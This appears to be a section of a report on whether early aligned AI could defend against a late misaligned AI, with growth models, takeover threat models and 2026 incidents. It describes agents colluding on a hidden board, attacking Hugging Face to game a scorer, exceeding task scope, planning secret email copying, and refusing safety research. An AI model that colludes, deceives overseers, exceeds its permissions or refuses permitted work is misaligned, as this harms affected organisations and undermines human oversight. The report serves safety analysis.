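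### Discoveries that favor destruction

Some technology might favor attackers at every level of investment. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares research to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white, for beneficial discoveries, or shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could build a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. Among billions of people, a few would want to destroy a city.

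Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at preventive policing and global governance. Michael Nielsen uses a narrower idea, the "recipe for ruin", which is something cheap and easy to make that could end humanity or kill more than 90 percent of it. He says nobody knows of one yet, but his candidates include engineered viruses and a simple nuclear bomb. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, once told the writer John McPhee about a bomb design so simple that he did not want to describe it, although a builder would still need nuclear material that is hard to get.

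Nielsen argues that aligned AI will speed the discovery of such recipes, because AI that understands nature well enough to produce great benefits will also uncover dangerous facts. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to both modern electronics and nuclear weapons. One aligned system may refuse to share those facts, but armies, open-source developers and others will set different limits. Safeguards are also cheap to remove. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

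Groups that might use a recipe for ruin do exist. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, tried to bring about the end of the world with chemical and biological weapons. It killed dozens of people, though its attacks mostly went badly. Nielsen fears that advanced AI will give such groups the competence they have lacked. He also thinks alignment research hastens this by making AI a better product. In his view, training on human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to succeed and helped start a race for more powerful systems.

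On his account, this advantage may grow during the defenders' head start, which is a problem for the optimists' timetable. Suppose each year of research at the old pace has a 2 percent chance of turning up a recipe for ruin. Fifty years of research then have a 64 percent chance. If AI does fifty years' worth in five, the total chance is the same, but defenders have a tenth of the time to prepare for whatever turns up. A late entrant could also skip the research by reading the published results.

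Nielsen considers the reply that people have always dealt with new dangers as they arose, and would now have AI to help. He agrees that this will work for most problems and for a while, but doubts that institutions can adapt fast enough when a discovery comes as a shock. The atomic bomb surprised even Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert who had assured President Truman that it would never go off. A better reply is that people can influence the order of discoveries by developing filters, sensors and secure software before pursuing research that makes attacks easier. Nielsen supports this approach, known as differential technological development, although he expects it to be less profitable than building better AI models.

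A cult that used a recipe for ruin would cause destruction and leave nobody in control. A misaligned AI that wanted to rule would have less use for one while it still needed people, except as a threat. Governments might doubt that threat, since carrying it out would also destroy the AI's own power supply. Nielsen regards AI takeover as only one instance of a vulnerable world, and thinks the basic problem is how much destructive power exists, whether humans or machines wield it. His argument is a good reason not to treat a world safe from takeover as safe overall, but it only modestly strengthens the case that a late entrant could take over.

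Some defenses could also give an attacker new advantages. Bostrom considers how a government might watch everyone closely enough to stop a single person from building a doomsday weapon, and acknowledges that the same surveillance could support a lasting tyranny. A world authority with these powers might stop anyone from building such a weapon, but a misaligned AI might then be able to take over by capturing that one institution instead of two hundred governments.

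## How could a late misaligned system be stronger than the early aligned ones?

A late misaligned system starts with less than the early aligned ones, which run on more chips, earn more money, and have had months or years to improve. The optimists' fourth premise is that the late system never becomes strong enough to overcome this lead. To do so, it would have to outgrow the early systems, use its resources much better than they use theirs, or find an attack that takes few resources.

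### How fast would it have to grow?

Suppose a late entrant begins with 0.1 percent of the defenders' resources, counting chips, money and machines together, and the defenders double theirs every year. To catch up, it has to close a 1,000-fold gap, which takes about ten more doublings than the defenders make in the same period. If it doubles every four months, it gains two doublings a year on them and catches up in about five years. If it doubles every month, it gains 11 a year and catches up in about 11 months. If it doubles once a year, as the defenders do, it stays at 0.1 percent of their resources.

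If the entrant starts with a fraction *r* of the defenders' resources, and its resources double *a* times a year while theirs double *d* times, it catches up after log₂(1/*r*) / (*a* − *d*) years, provided *a* is larger than *d*. The table assumes the defenders' resources double once a year.

| Entrant's starting share | Doubles every 6 months | Doubles every 4 months | Doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
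| 10% | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 3.6 months |
| 1% | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 7 months |
| 0.1% | 10 years | 5 years | 11 months |
| 0.001% | 17 years | 8.3 years | 18 months |

The growth rate matters much more than the starting size. An entrant that doubles monthly needs only about seven extra months if it starts with 0.001 percent instead of 0.1 percent. If it starts with 0.1 percent but doubles every four months instead of every month, it needs about four extra years. Monthly doubling is plausible for an AI that is copying itself onto badly defended servers, but only until it runs out of them. After that it needs new chips and power plants, which take much longer to build.

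The model leaves out detection. Suppose investigators have a 5 percent chance each month of finding the entrant and shutting it down. An entrant that needs 11 months then has a 57 percent chance of reaching parity, while one that needs five years has less than a 5 percent chance. In reality, the monthly risk would rise as the entrant grew. An entrant that doubles monthly from 0.1 percent passes 10 percent after about seven months, after which it would be one of the largest computing operations in the world.

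Defenders can also slow an entrant that they can't shut down. If they notice it after six months of monthly doubling and slow its growth to their own rate, perhaps by closing its accounts and securing the servers it was about to take, its share stays at about 4.5 percent.

The last omission helps the attacker, because some attacks don't require as many resources as the defenders have. If 1 percent of the defenders' resources were enough, the entrant that doubles monthly would have them in under four months, and the one that doubles every four months would have them in 20 months. If an attack needed almost no resources, growth would hardly matter.

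### The price of being careful

Safety measures slow the defenders down. They test models before using them, keep people in charge of some decisions and turn down some profitable work, while a reckless entrant may skip all of this. But an ordinary slowdown is too small to close a thousandfold gap quickly. If precautions cut the defenders' growth by a fifth, so that they double 0.8 times a year while the entrant doubles once, the entrant would need about 50 years to catch up. To catch up in five years by this route alone, the entrant would have to double three times a year while the defenders doubled once, so precautions would have to cut the defenders' growth by two-thirds.

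The same proportional slowdown matters more in a faster world. If AI lets a reckless actor double its resources every month, and precautions still slow the defenders' growth by a fifth, the reckless actor gains 2.4 doublings a year on the defenders and catches up in a little over four years. Delay also does more harm during a fight than during peaceful growth. Defenders could remove this disadvantage by dropping the precautions, but they might then create a misaligned system of their own.

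A late entrant could gain a much larger advantage by improving itself without review. Suppose each round of improvement takes two weeks, and defenders then test the new version for eight weeks before letting it design the next. The defenders complete about five rounds a year, while an AI that skips the tests completes 26. If each round makes a system 10 percent better by some measure, the defenders' system becomes about 1.6 times as good in a year and the untested system about 12 times as good.

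Defenders could have this advantage too, but they give it up to keep their systems aligned. They can recover some of it by using AI to test faster, and they have enough chips to try many improvements at once. The entrant may not finish a round in two weeks, because experiments need chips and it has few. It also has a reason to go slowly, because if it can't be sure that its successor will share its goals, it faces the same alignment problem its builders did. A cautious misaligned AI would test its successors as well, while a careless one might lose control to a successor just as dangerous to people.

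### What copying and secrecy can add

A late system can start from what the early systems have discovered. Its builders may have read the defenders' published research, trained their model on the outputs of an aligned one, or stolen an aligned model's weights and retrained it. Copying is much faster than discovering, so a reckless actor can make very fast progress for a while.

That growth slows as the entrant approaches the defenders, because it has less left to copy. An entrant that copied everything the defenders knew would match their knowledge but still have fewer chips. To pull ahead, it would have to discover something they had missed. Copying therefore raises the entrant's starting point and shortens the defenders' head start, but it doesn't by itself explain how the entrant could win.

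When a model is stolen, defenders still have the original, so they can retrain a copy as a reckless actor might, put it in a sealed test environment and watch how it attacks. These tests become less informative as the stolen model improves itself and grows less like the original.

A late misaligned system's secrecy is harder for defenders to match. Software companies announce their security fixes and governments debate their budgets in public, so the system can study the defenses before the defenders know it exists. Defenders could keep more of this secret, but hospitals and utilities have to know about a defense to install it.

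Staying hidden limits how much an AI can grow, though. It can't openly buy a data center or take over a well-known company's servers, and it may have to leave most of the chips it controls idle so that nobody notices their electricity use.

### Herd's argument for striking first

Herd thinks an AI could hide and grow quickly at the same time. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), he imagines a world in which many owners have obedient AGI that can improve itself. One owner orders a system to hide and build factories that build more factories. The system uses these factories to make itself more intelligent, then develops new ways of attacking until it has one that would succeed at a level of violence its owner accepts. If investigators would find ordinary factories, it can build underground or, if necessary, far from Earth.

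Herd's examples of attacks include drones and missiles aimed at rival data centers and the people who control them, and faked messages that set off nuclear launches. He also mentions diverting asteroids and making the sun explode. Nobody knows how to do the second, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He thinks surprise explosions are easier to cause than to prevent, and that a superintelligence would find better options than he can.

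Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once. Each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Players who meet repeatedly can punish a betrayal next time, but here the betrayal may leave nobody able to respond. The number of players also keeps growing. Herd thinks people could survive for a while with a handful of superintelligent systems under a few governments, much as they have so far survived nine countries having nuclear weapons, but not indefinitely.

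In terms of the growth model, he assumes that the attacker's doubling time is much shorter than everyone else's, or that it can win well before parity. He reasons that the other owners could also order their systems to build robot armies in secret, but hold back because they hope for peace. If defenders were already using aligned AI to expand their factories and search for hidden ones, the attacker's advantage would be smaller than he suggests.

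As mentioned earlier, a reader replied that a first strike that wins so easily would also work as a pivotal act. The reader added that if stopping everyone else from building AI is too hard, then even an AI that attacks first and wins can't prevent someone from building another that displaces it, so its victory may not last.

This matters more when aligned AI comes first. If the defenders have a 16-month head start, they have all 16 months to make a protective first move before the late entrant can attack.

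Herd answers that an act can be possible but difficult. In a world where AI improves fairly gradually, he expects a pivotal act to mean sabotaging other projects through their software and then watching everyone closely enough to prevent new ones. This could fail or lead to nuclear war. People with good intentions would therefore put it off, perhaps until the only remaining options were even bloodier. The least scrupulous owner would find it easier to give the order and would tend to move first.

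After two days of discussion, Herd added that the danger now seemed obvious enough that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spread. He hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium on further AGI, share the benefits widely to win other governments' support, and enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. This outcome depends on the courage and good sense of a few leaders, and he asks for help judging how likely it is.

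Others think that even planning such a move is a mistake. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* argues that the case for having one developer forcibly shut down all other AGI projects is flawed, and that this aim harms the institutions that adopt it. Christiano adds that states would resist. A company with enough power to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, so governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks ordinary political efforts to restrict dangerous AI are more likely to succeed, although achieving such a policy would be unusual by historical standards.

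The reply shows at most that defenders have an opportunity. They may have good reasons not to take it, and a late entrant that doesn't care about those reasons can take its own opportunity later. But defenders who reject a worldwide shutdown can still use their head start for smaller precautions, such as searching for hidden data centers and arranging emergency powers. Each precaution makes a surprise attack less likely to succeed, so the first attacker's advantage depends on how much the defenders did during the head start.

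### Tyre's conditions

Herd quotes Eli Tyre, another LessWrong writer, who makes the argument more systematically. In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Tyre argues that a preemptive pivotal act is necessary if conflict between powerful AI systems depends on a technology that both favors either attackers or intelligence over resources, and is either cheap or hard to detect when developed and used.

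To explain what it means to reward intelligence, Tyre imagines two AI systems fighting with fleets of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other with 150. If the less intelligent system needs only a few extra drones to make the fight even, the side with more resources wins. If it needs a hundred times as many drones as its opponent, even a large majority of the world's resources may not be enough to protect the defenders.

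This exchange rate can be added to the growth model. If a more intelligent entrant can beat an opponent with ten times its resources, it has to reach only 10 percent of the defenders' resources. Starting from 0.1 percent, it would get there in about seven months instead of 11 if it doubled monthly, and in 3.3 years instead of five if it doubled every four months. If the aligned systems are more intelligent, the exchange rate favors them.

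The technology would have to be cheap or easy to hide because the world can sometimes restrict an expensive weapon, as it has with nuclear weapons. Tyre worries about a weapon that an AI could develop for a few hundred dollars, as in Yudkowsky's example of an AI that orders proteins by email and bribes someone to mix them.

Tyre finds all these conditions plausible because an attacker chooses where to fight and needs only one area that favors it, much as in the single domain theorem. One of his readers doubted this, since Russia also had many ways to attack Ukraine and did not quickly defeat it. German submarines had a great advantage over Allied shipping in the First World War, but winning in the Atlantic would not have won the war. Tyre suggests that aggressors usually want to take what their victims have, so they seldom try to destroy everything. He also suspects that people remember the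 more even conflicts because one-sided ones end quickly or never begin. He is unsure what to conclude.

Tyre's first suggestion limits his argument here. A misaligned AI that wants power, factories and chips is trying to take them from its victims, so it may not be able to use the weapons that most favor an attacker.

The conditions could also be false at first and become true later. Tyre expects each generation of AI that can do science and engineering to discover new technologies, so every few months there would be another chance of finding one that meets his conditions. If that chance were 10 percent per generation, the chance over ten generations would be about 65 percent. However, when aligned systems lead, the defenders see each new technology first and can look for a countermeasure before a reckless actor discovers the technology.

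If no technology ever meets the conditions, Tyre thinks many fairly well-aligned systems could defeat even the most powerful one, as long as it was not far ahead of the next best and the others did not collude with it. A misaligned AI might then win slowly, by investing well, selling better products and doing faster AI research for months or years until it also had more resources. This resembles the five-year case in the growth model. Defenders would have a long time to notice an unusually successful company, but they would need a legal reason to act against it.

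### Would defenders see a new method coming?

A late entrant could gain most from a training method that made the defenders' systems obsolete. Since the defenders do most of the world's AI research, they should normally find such a method first. But if a reckless actor does 1 percent of the research, and each discovery is equally likely to come from any part of it, that actor has a 1 percent chance of making any particular discovery first. Over 20 important discoveries, it has about an 18 percent chance of making at least one first. The discovery would also have to be large enough to matter before the defenders learned of it.

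Byrnes, who is pessimistic about defending the world with good AGIs, thinks a discovery of that size is coming. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models will never reach superintelligence, but that a different method, closer to the way the human brain learns, will. His evidence that such a method exists is that people invented farming, computers and rockets with more or less the same kind of brain that evolved on the savannah. Nobody knows how the cortex makes this possible, so at least one extremely powerful learning method remains undiscovered.

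Byrnes makes several guesses about how suddenly it would arrive:

- Training a system of human ability would take something like one gaming chip, and a thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-4.
- Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*.
- That step would last two years at most, and might happen within a single training run.
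- Once the method was known, tens of thousands of actors could use it.

If he is right, controls on large data centers would do little, and the growth model's starting share would hardly matter, because an AI that began with a few chips could still outthink systems running on millions. Byrnes also denies that early AI could exploit all the available opportunities in advance. Even if modestly capable AGIs had been spreading around the world for five years, he argues, a later system equal to a million very fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would still find opportunities that they had been unable to use. He adds that dividing the rise to superintelligence into three or five steps would not prevent this, because at least one step would be large enough for the new system to overpower all earlier ones.

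That last claim needs unequal steps or a very strong advantage for intelligence. Suppose the whole rise makes a system 1,000 times as effective with the same resources. If it happens in five equal steps, each makes the system about four times as effective. An entrant that took one step before the defenders did would gain only that factor of four, far too little to overcome a thousandfold disadvantage in resources. A single step covering the whole rise would be far more dangerous, because the first system to take it would gain enough to offset that disadvantage.

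Byrnes's view is also hard to apply here, because this question is about early aligned systems that can transform research and the economy, and he thinks language models will never do that. If he is right, the early systems must already use the new method, so a late entrant would have no monopoly on it. If language models do transform the economy, his account of their limits needs revising, though they might still lose to later systems that use a better method.

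### The case for continuity

Christiano, disagreeing with Yudkowsky, expects capable AI to have visible predecessors. He says that current ways of training AI improve its intelligence gradually, with no sudden jump from weak systems to very strong ones, and he thinks Yudkowsky is overconfident in expecting this to change. This doesn't entirely reassure him, because he sees no natural barrier near human ability, so weak systems and very strong ones may be only a few years apart. He agrees that people would have very little chance of keeping control if an incredibly powerful misaligned AI were already running.

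One objection to Byrnes is that someone would already have found such a profitable method. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but cites wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin as things people could have invented years earlier. Neither gave its inventor much power over everyone else. The examples suggest that people overlook simple ideas, but they are weaker evidence that one idea could let its inventor defeat the rest of the world.

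A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* makes a stronger objection. Early versions of a new method usually work badly, but developers can make up for this by using more computing power or combining it with existing models. The commenter therefore expects someone with a huge cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. If so, the defenders would get the new method first, because they own the clusters.

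Byrnes and the commenter disagree partly about how much work remains once an AI reaches human ability. Byrnes points to AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, which started from nothing. It took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and little more to go far beyond it. The commenter estimates that going far beyond it took 30 to 300 times as much computing, and expects extra computing to help less once AI matches the best human experts. On the commenter's figures, a tenfold increase in computing would then raise ability by 1.2 standard deviations of human skill. The gap between a skilled human and strongly superhuman play is about 5.5 standard deviations, so closing it at that rate would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing. A defender might have that much to spare, but someone with a few chips would not.

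Byrnes replies that a gradual rise requires a bottleneck that lets a system do impressive things but keeps it from becoming superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of work. He can't see what that bottleneck would be. The commenter answers that early versions might need a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain to match an expert, and that removing this inefficiency could take a long time. Neither can cite a measurement, because nobody has built such a system.

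There is also an economic reason to expect late systems to resemble early ones. If training a powerful model costs far more than running it, most organisations will use a copy of an existing one. Rivals that train their own will probably follow a method that has already worked, because a failed attempt would be expensive. By the time training becomes cheap enough for small, reckless developers, the leaders should be well ahead. A late entrant would then be a familiar kind of system with different goals, since developers can give similar models different final training. This would be close to the easiest case for defenders. But the argument assumes that training remains expensive, which Byrnes denies.

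### Fast jumps without a new method

Ability could also jump without the kind of new method Byrnes expects. Suppose the best model solves 2 percent of a set of unfamiliar puzzles in January and its successor solves 60 percent in July. A defense that depended on AI being bad at such puzzles would become useless in less time than many organisations take to install a patch. Some of the progress might have come before January without showing in the score, since a model may improve a great deal before it solves its first puzzle. But if the defenders' own systems made the jump, the defenders would learn of it before a reckless actor could use it.

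A late entrant might also get stronger without any change to its weights, if someone improves the software that connects it to tools and manages the information it works with. A thief might therefore get more from a stolen model than defenders expected from their tests. Defenders can guard against this by testing their models with the best such software they can build, and repeating the tests as the software improves.

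Defenders would have more trouble preparing for the sudden method Byrnes describes. Aligned AI could help them search for it before a reckless actor found it, but Byrnes warns that news of how it worked would speed up the race. If they kept it secret, they could not warn the public in detail or get much outside help with defenses. He thinks a group with a long lead and excellent secrecy could slow down to test the new systems, but this would realistically gain only months.

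## What if the aligned systems the world relies on fail?

A late entrant with a few rented servers might need months or years of growth to match the defenders. It could skip most of that by taking over what the defenders have already built. The optimists' fifth premise is that the early systems and their successors stay aligned. This premise matters a great deal because by then these systems would be running much of the economy.

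### A more automated world has more to seize

An AI needs people less as robots do more of the economy's work, and a late entrant could capture those robots. Automated factories could then build it more robots, and automated laboratories could run its experiments. Robots can also use force. In *AI 2027*, drones kill the people who survive the engineered diseases.

AI that runs power grids, ports or payment systems already has access that an attacker would have to break in to get. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that losses of control have so far happened in cyberspace but could easily happen in financial markets.

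In the earlier growth model, a late entrant that starts with 0.1 percent as many resources as the defenders and doubles its holdings every month reaches 5 percent in about six months. But if robots and factories worth 5 percent of the defenders' resources all take updates from one supplier, an attacker who controlled those updates might reach 5 percent in a day.

Some defenses are more dangerous to lose than others. An attacker who takes over a fleet of police drones could use it as an army, which is worse than switching off a building's air filters. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin therefore prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves", since a powerful AI could take over a central system for finding threats and use it against the people it protects. Kokotajlo shares this preference but thinks people sometimes have to rely on the second kind, as when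 societies catch murderers because they can't give everyone body armor that works. A hardened world would probably contain both kinds of defense.

### Copies of one model can fail together

Suppose 1,000 workers each have an independent 1 percent chance of betraying their employer. About ten will, and the other 990 can stop them. Now suppose the workers are copies of one AI model, and there is a 1 percent chance that its training left a flaw that leads to betrayal. Usually none of them will betray the employer, but one time in a hundred they all might. The average number of traitors is the same in both cases, but only the copies can leave the employer with nobody to rely on.

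Real copies see different information and do not always act alike, but an incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how similarly they can behave. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

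Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, they recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

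The 90 percent figure covers only agents that had already found the board, a small minority of those OpenAI started. It suggests that a plan that appeals to one copy is likely to appeal to most others that hear of it, but it doesn't mean that nine in ten copies would join any attack. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post with the same title, writes that an unreleased OpenAI model was the main model involved and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. Two models from one developer may therefore offer less protection than two from different developers.

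A shared flaw can also defeat monitoring. If one copy of a model checks another's work, as in the automated alignment study described earlier, it is least likely to catch flaws that both copies have.

### How defenders could lose control of their own AI

People could be wrong from the beginning in thinking that the early systems are aligned. This report's question assumes they are right. If they are wrong, the danger comes from the first powerful AI rather than a later one. But people at the time could not tell which situation they were in just by watching the systems behave well, because a patient misaligned system would hide its aims.

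A successor could also lose the alignment that earlier versions had. If each new generation has an independent 2 percent chance of becoming misaligned without anyone noticing, the chance that this happens at least once in 20 generations is about 33 percent. Even training meant to make a model safer may cause new problems. Hindustan Times reports that in November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that the behavior came from training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

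The third possibility is that an outsider captures or misleads a system whose goals are fine. Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) describes how a pro-Chinese hacking group tricked an AI agent into collecting login details across a target's network by telling it that the operation was an authorized security test. In another case, an attacker got an AI assistant that manages a digital wallet to hand over about $175,000. Outsiders can also compromise a model by corrupting the data used to train it. In October 2025, AISI reported work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that this is easier than people had believed.

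A misaligned AI that arrives late might be better than human criminals at deceiving the defenders' AI, because it could try thousands of false stories on a copy of the defenders' model before using the best one on the real system. The defenders' AI could then do great damage even if its goals stayed the same.

These failures call for different precautions. Better tests help most if the early systems were never aligned. If a successor is misaligned, defenders can return to an earlier version, provided they have kept it and the successor doesn't yet control the machines it runs on. Neither measure does much to stop an aligned system from being deceived. To guard against deception, an AI running a power grid needs limits on what any single instruction can make it do, and a separate way to check who gave the instruction.

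### Would anyone notice faulty defenses?

The main objection to Buterin's optimism is that the AIs building his defenses could be the same ones planning a takeover. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher replying in Kokotajlo's discussion, points out that in *AI 2027* all the defensive technology would come from AI, and the best AIs are secretly allied. If a defense would block their takeover, they could choose not to build it, or build it badly.

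Tom Davidson doubted that misaligned AIs could withhold good ideas for defenses without giving themselves away. A developer's staff could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defenses, and separately ask human experts for the same. If the experts have an excellent idea that the AI left out, the omission is evidence of misalignment, and the staff can train the AI not to hold back. He conceded that the company in the scenario, OpenBrain, probably wouldn't go to this much trouble.

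Kokotajlo expects the omission to go unnoticed. A misaligned AI could visibly fund many defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it. Some employees might become suspicious, but they could not persuade enough of their colleagues, since people always disagree about which projects matter most. He compares them to members of the public who want OpenAI to limit its own power and cannot tell whether its failure to do so is sinister. Lukas Finnveden replied that pressure from nearly all of civil society and the American government would affect OpenAI, and that a company united behind defensive work would have similar influence over its AI. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true of a company that doesn't trust its AI, but he had been imagining one whose leaders trust it.

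Tests of current models provide a little evidence. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to take part in safety research. An open refusal delays the work, but it is much less dangerous than a hidden flaw because people know they need to get the work done another way. AISI cautions that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of succeeding, which these tests might not catch.

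The objection is weaker if aligned AI comes first. Any secret alliance then has to form later, when a successor goes wrong or a late entrant captures existing systems. By then, honest systems will have spent months building defenses. A lamp they designed in 2029 will still kill germs in 2031 even if the newer AI is misaligned, and an old mathematical proof will still hold. Software that needs constant updates is more vulnerable, because each update gives the newer AI another chance to weaken it.

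An alliance among misaligned AIs might not hold either. Finnveden expects several misaligned superintelligences to cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter suggested that one of them might do better by helping humans defeat the others in return for, say, 80 percent of future resources, since an even split among three AIs would give it only a third. Finnveden agreed that an alliance was not certain but doubted that humanity would credibly offer so much.

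### Buterin's three preconditions

Buterin's countermeasures depend on the three conditions mentioned earlier: local control of physical security, defenses that an attacker can't hack all at once, and information that no single AI controls.

He thinks physical security could end up either centralized or local. Some countries' police forces are highly centralized and others are local, and AI may force all of them to reorganize. Governments could take the easy course and all depend on one supplier, such as the American data company Palantir, or they could combine open-source technology with locally developed equipment. The local authority could itself be an AI, as long as the attacker doesn't control it.

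Using different suppliers also makes it harder to hack every region's defenses at once. Suppose 20 regions each have a 50 percent chance of resisting an attack. If their systems are entirely independent, the attacker's chance of defeating all 20 is about one in a million. If all 20 run the same software and one flaw opens every system, the chance is 50 percent. With independent systems, the attacker would still defeat ten regions on average, but the others could help them recover.

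A recent test suggests that each region's chance of resisting may be lower than defenders hoped. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI secured it with outside help and did not deliberately include a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of their target in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and cost $168. Attacking a thousand such networks at that price would cost $168,000, which would not stop a late entrant.

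The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The network had automatic protection but no people or AI responding to alarms. AISI had turned off one important Windows defense for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Even so, a defense plan now looks unsafe if it relies on hardened networks to keep attackers out without active monitoring.

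Buterin's third condition is about persuasion. He fears that an AI could convince people that they don't need defenses and that anyone building them is a criminal. He wants people to have more varied sources of information, and AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. An early example is a Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumors on the user's phone. Getting everyone to adopt such tools quickly would be hard, but he thinks it may be enough to protect the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the key decisions. Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI tends to come first, nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis.

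### The costs and benefits of several developers

Buterin's deeper worry is that one actor will get so far ahead that nobody can check its AI. He expects political pressure to tie such an AI closely to the armed forces. Kokotajlo agrees that relying on one dominant AI is a mistake, but he would prefer that countries jointly govern AGI development. Davidson concludes from Buterin's argument that a world where only one laboratory solves alignment may be safer than people think, and that merging all AGI projects into one would be unwise.

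Each additional developer also raises the chance that at least one is reckless. Suppose each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of building a misaligned system, and that takeover is certain if all of them do. If only some do, suppose the aligned systems fail to stop the misaligned ones 10 percent of the time in one scenario and 30 percent in another.

| Developers | Chance that at least one system is misaligned | Takeover risk if aligned systems fail 10% of the time | Takeover risk if they fail 30% of the time |
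|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 41% | 4.1% | 12% |
| 10 | 65% | 6.5% | 20% |

Under these assumptions, two or three developers are safer than one, but adding more raises the risk again. In a poorly defended world, where aligned systems fail 30 percent of the time, five developers are already riskier than one, so stronger defenses make having several developers safer.

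The table probably exaggerates the benefit, because developers copy one another. Demski notes that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data. Suppose half of each developer's 10 percent risk comes from a flaw they all share. With three developers, and aligned systems that fail 10 percent of the time, the risk of takeover is then about 6.4 percent instead of 2.8 percent. This is still better than relying on one developer, but adding more developers cannot bring the risk below 5 percent.

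Competition can also make each developer less careful. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects the extra work of aligning a system to set a company back by more than that, so a careful company would fall behind in a close race. Aligned systems that already lead a late entrant have time for some delay, though it shortens their lead.

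Governments can get some of the benefits of diversity without encouraging more companies to train powerful models. They can divide important work among existing careful developers, buy robots and sensors from different manufacturers, and keep older models available. These steps make it harder to capture everything at once and add few new sources of misaligned systems.

### What the incidents of 2026 show

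The Hugging Face attack was the most serious of many incidents. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organisations' systems during its hacking tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) explains that a configuration mistake had left a test environment connected to the internet. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic found these cases by searching 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic later discovered a fourth case, which the search had missed partly because it relied on AI.

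Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI's agents had actively worked around their restrictions, whereas Anthropic, Google and Meta traced their incidents to misconfigured tests. Besides the Medicare portal intrusion described earlier, OpenAI had by late September notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected. During one of AISI's own tests, agents also took what AISI called "possible, sustained, and new" unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

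In September, AISI published results from simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, run before the model's release. AISI was checking whether Astra would carry out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that its real targets use. Astra completed such an attack, outside the permitted scope of its task, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval.

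OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never exceeded its authority, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol.

Both sets of results may be accurate, because a developer can fix a known kind of failure without fixing a related one. AISI warns that a full assessment would have to find failures that no earlier model has shown. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, and Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs that it was in a simulation. AISI's results are therefore a poor estimate of how often the public version would attack anyone, but they do suggest that one developer's tests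 can't establish whether a model is aligned.

These incidents don't show that an aligned system would betray the people who rely on it. A system that reliably did what its overseers intended would not have attacked Hugging Face, so these models were not aligned in the sense used here. The agents also weren't trying to rule anyone. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents tampered with their records to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. But the investigators had only six days on site and mainly studied one week of activity. OpenAI could also redact their findings, though the investigators say they noted any redactions that were important to their conclusions.

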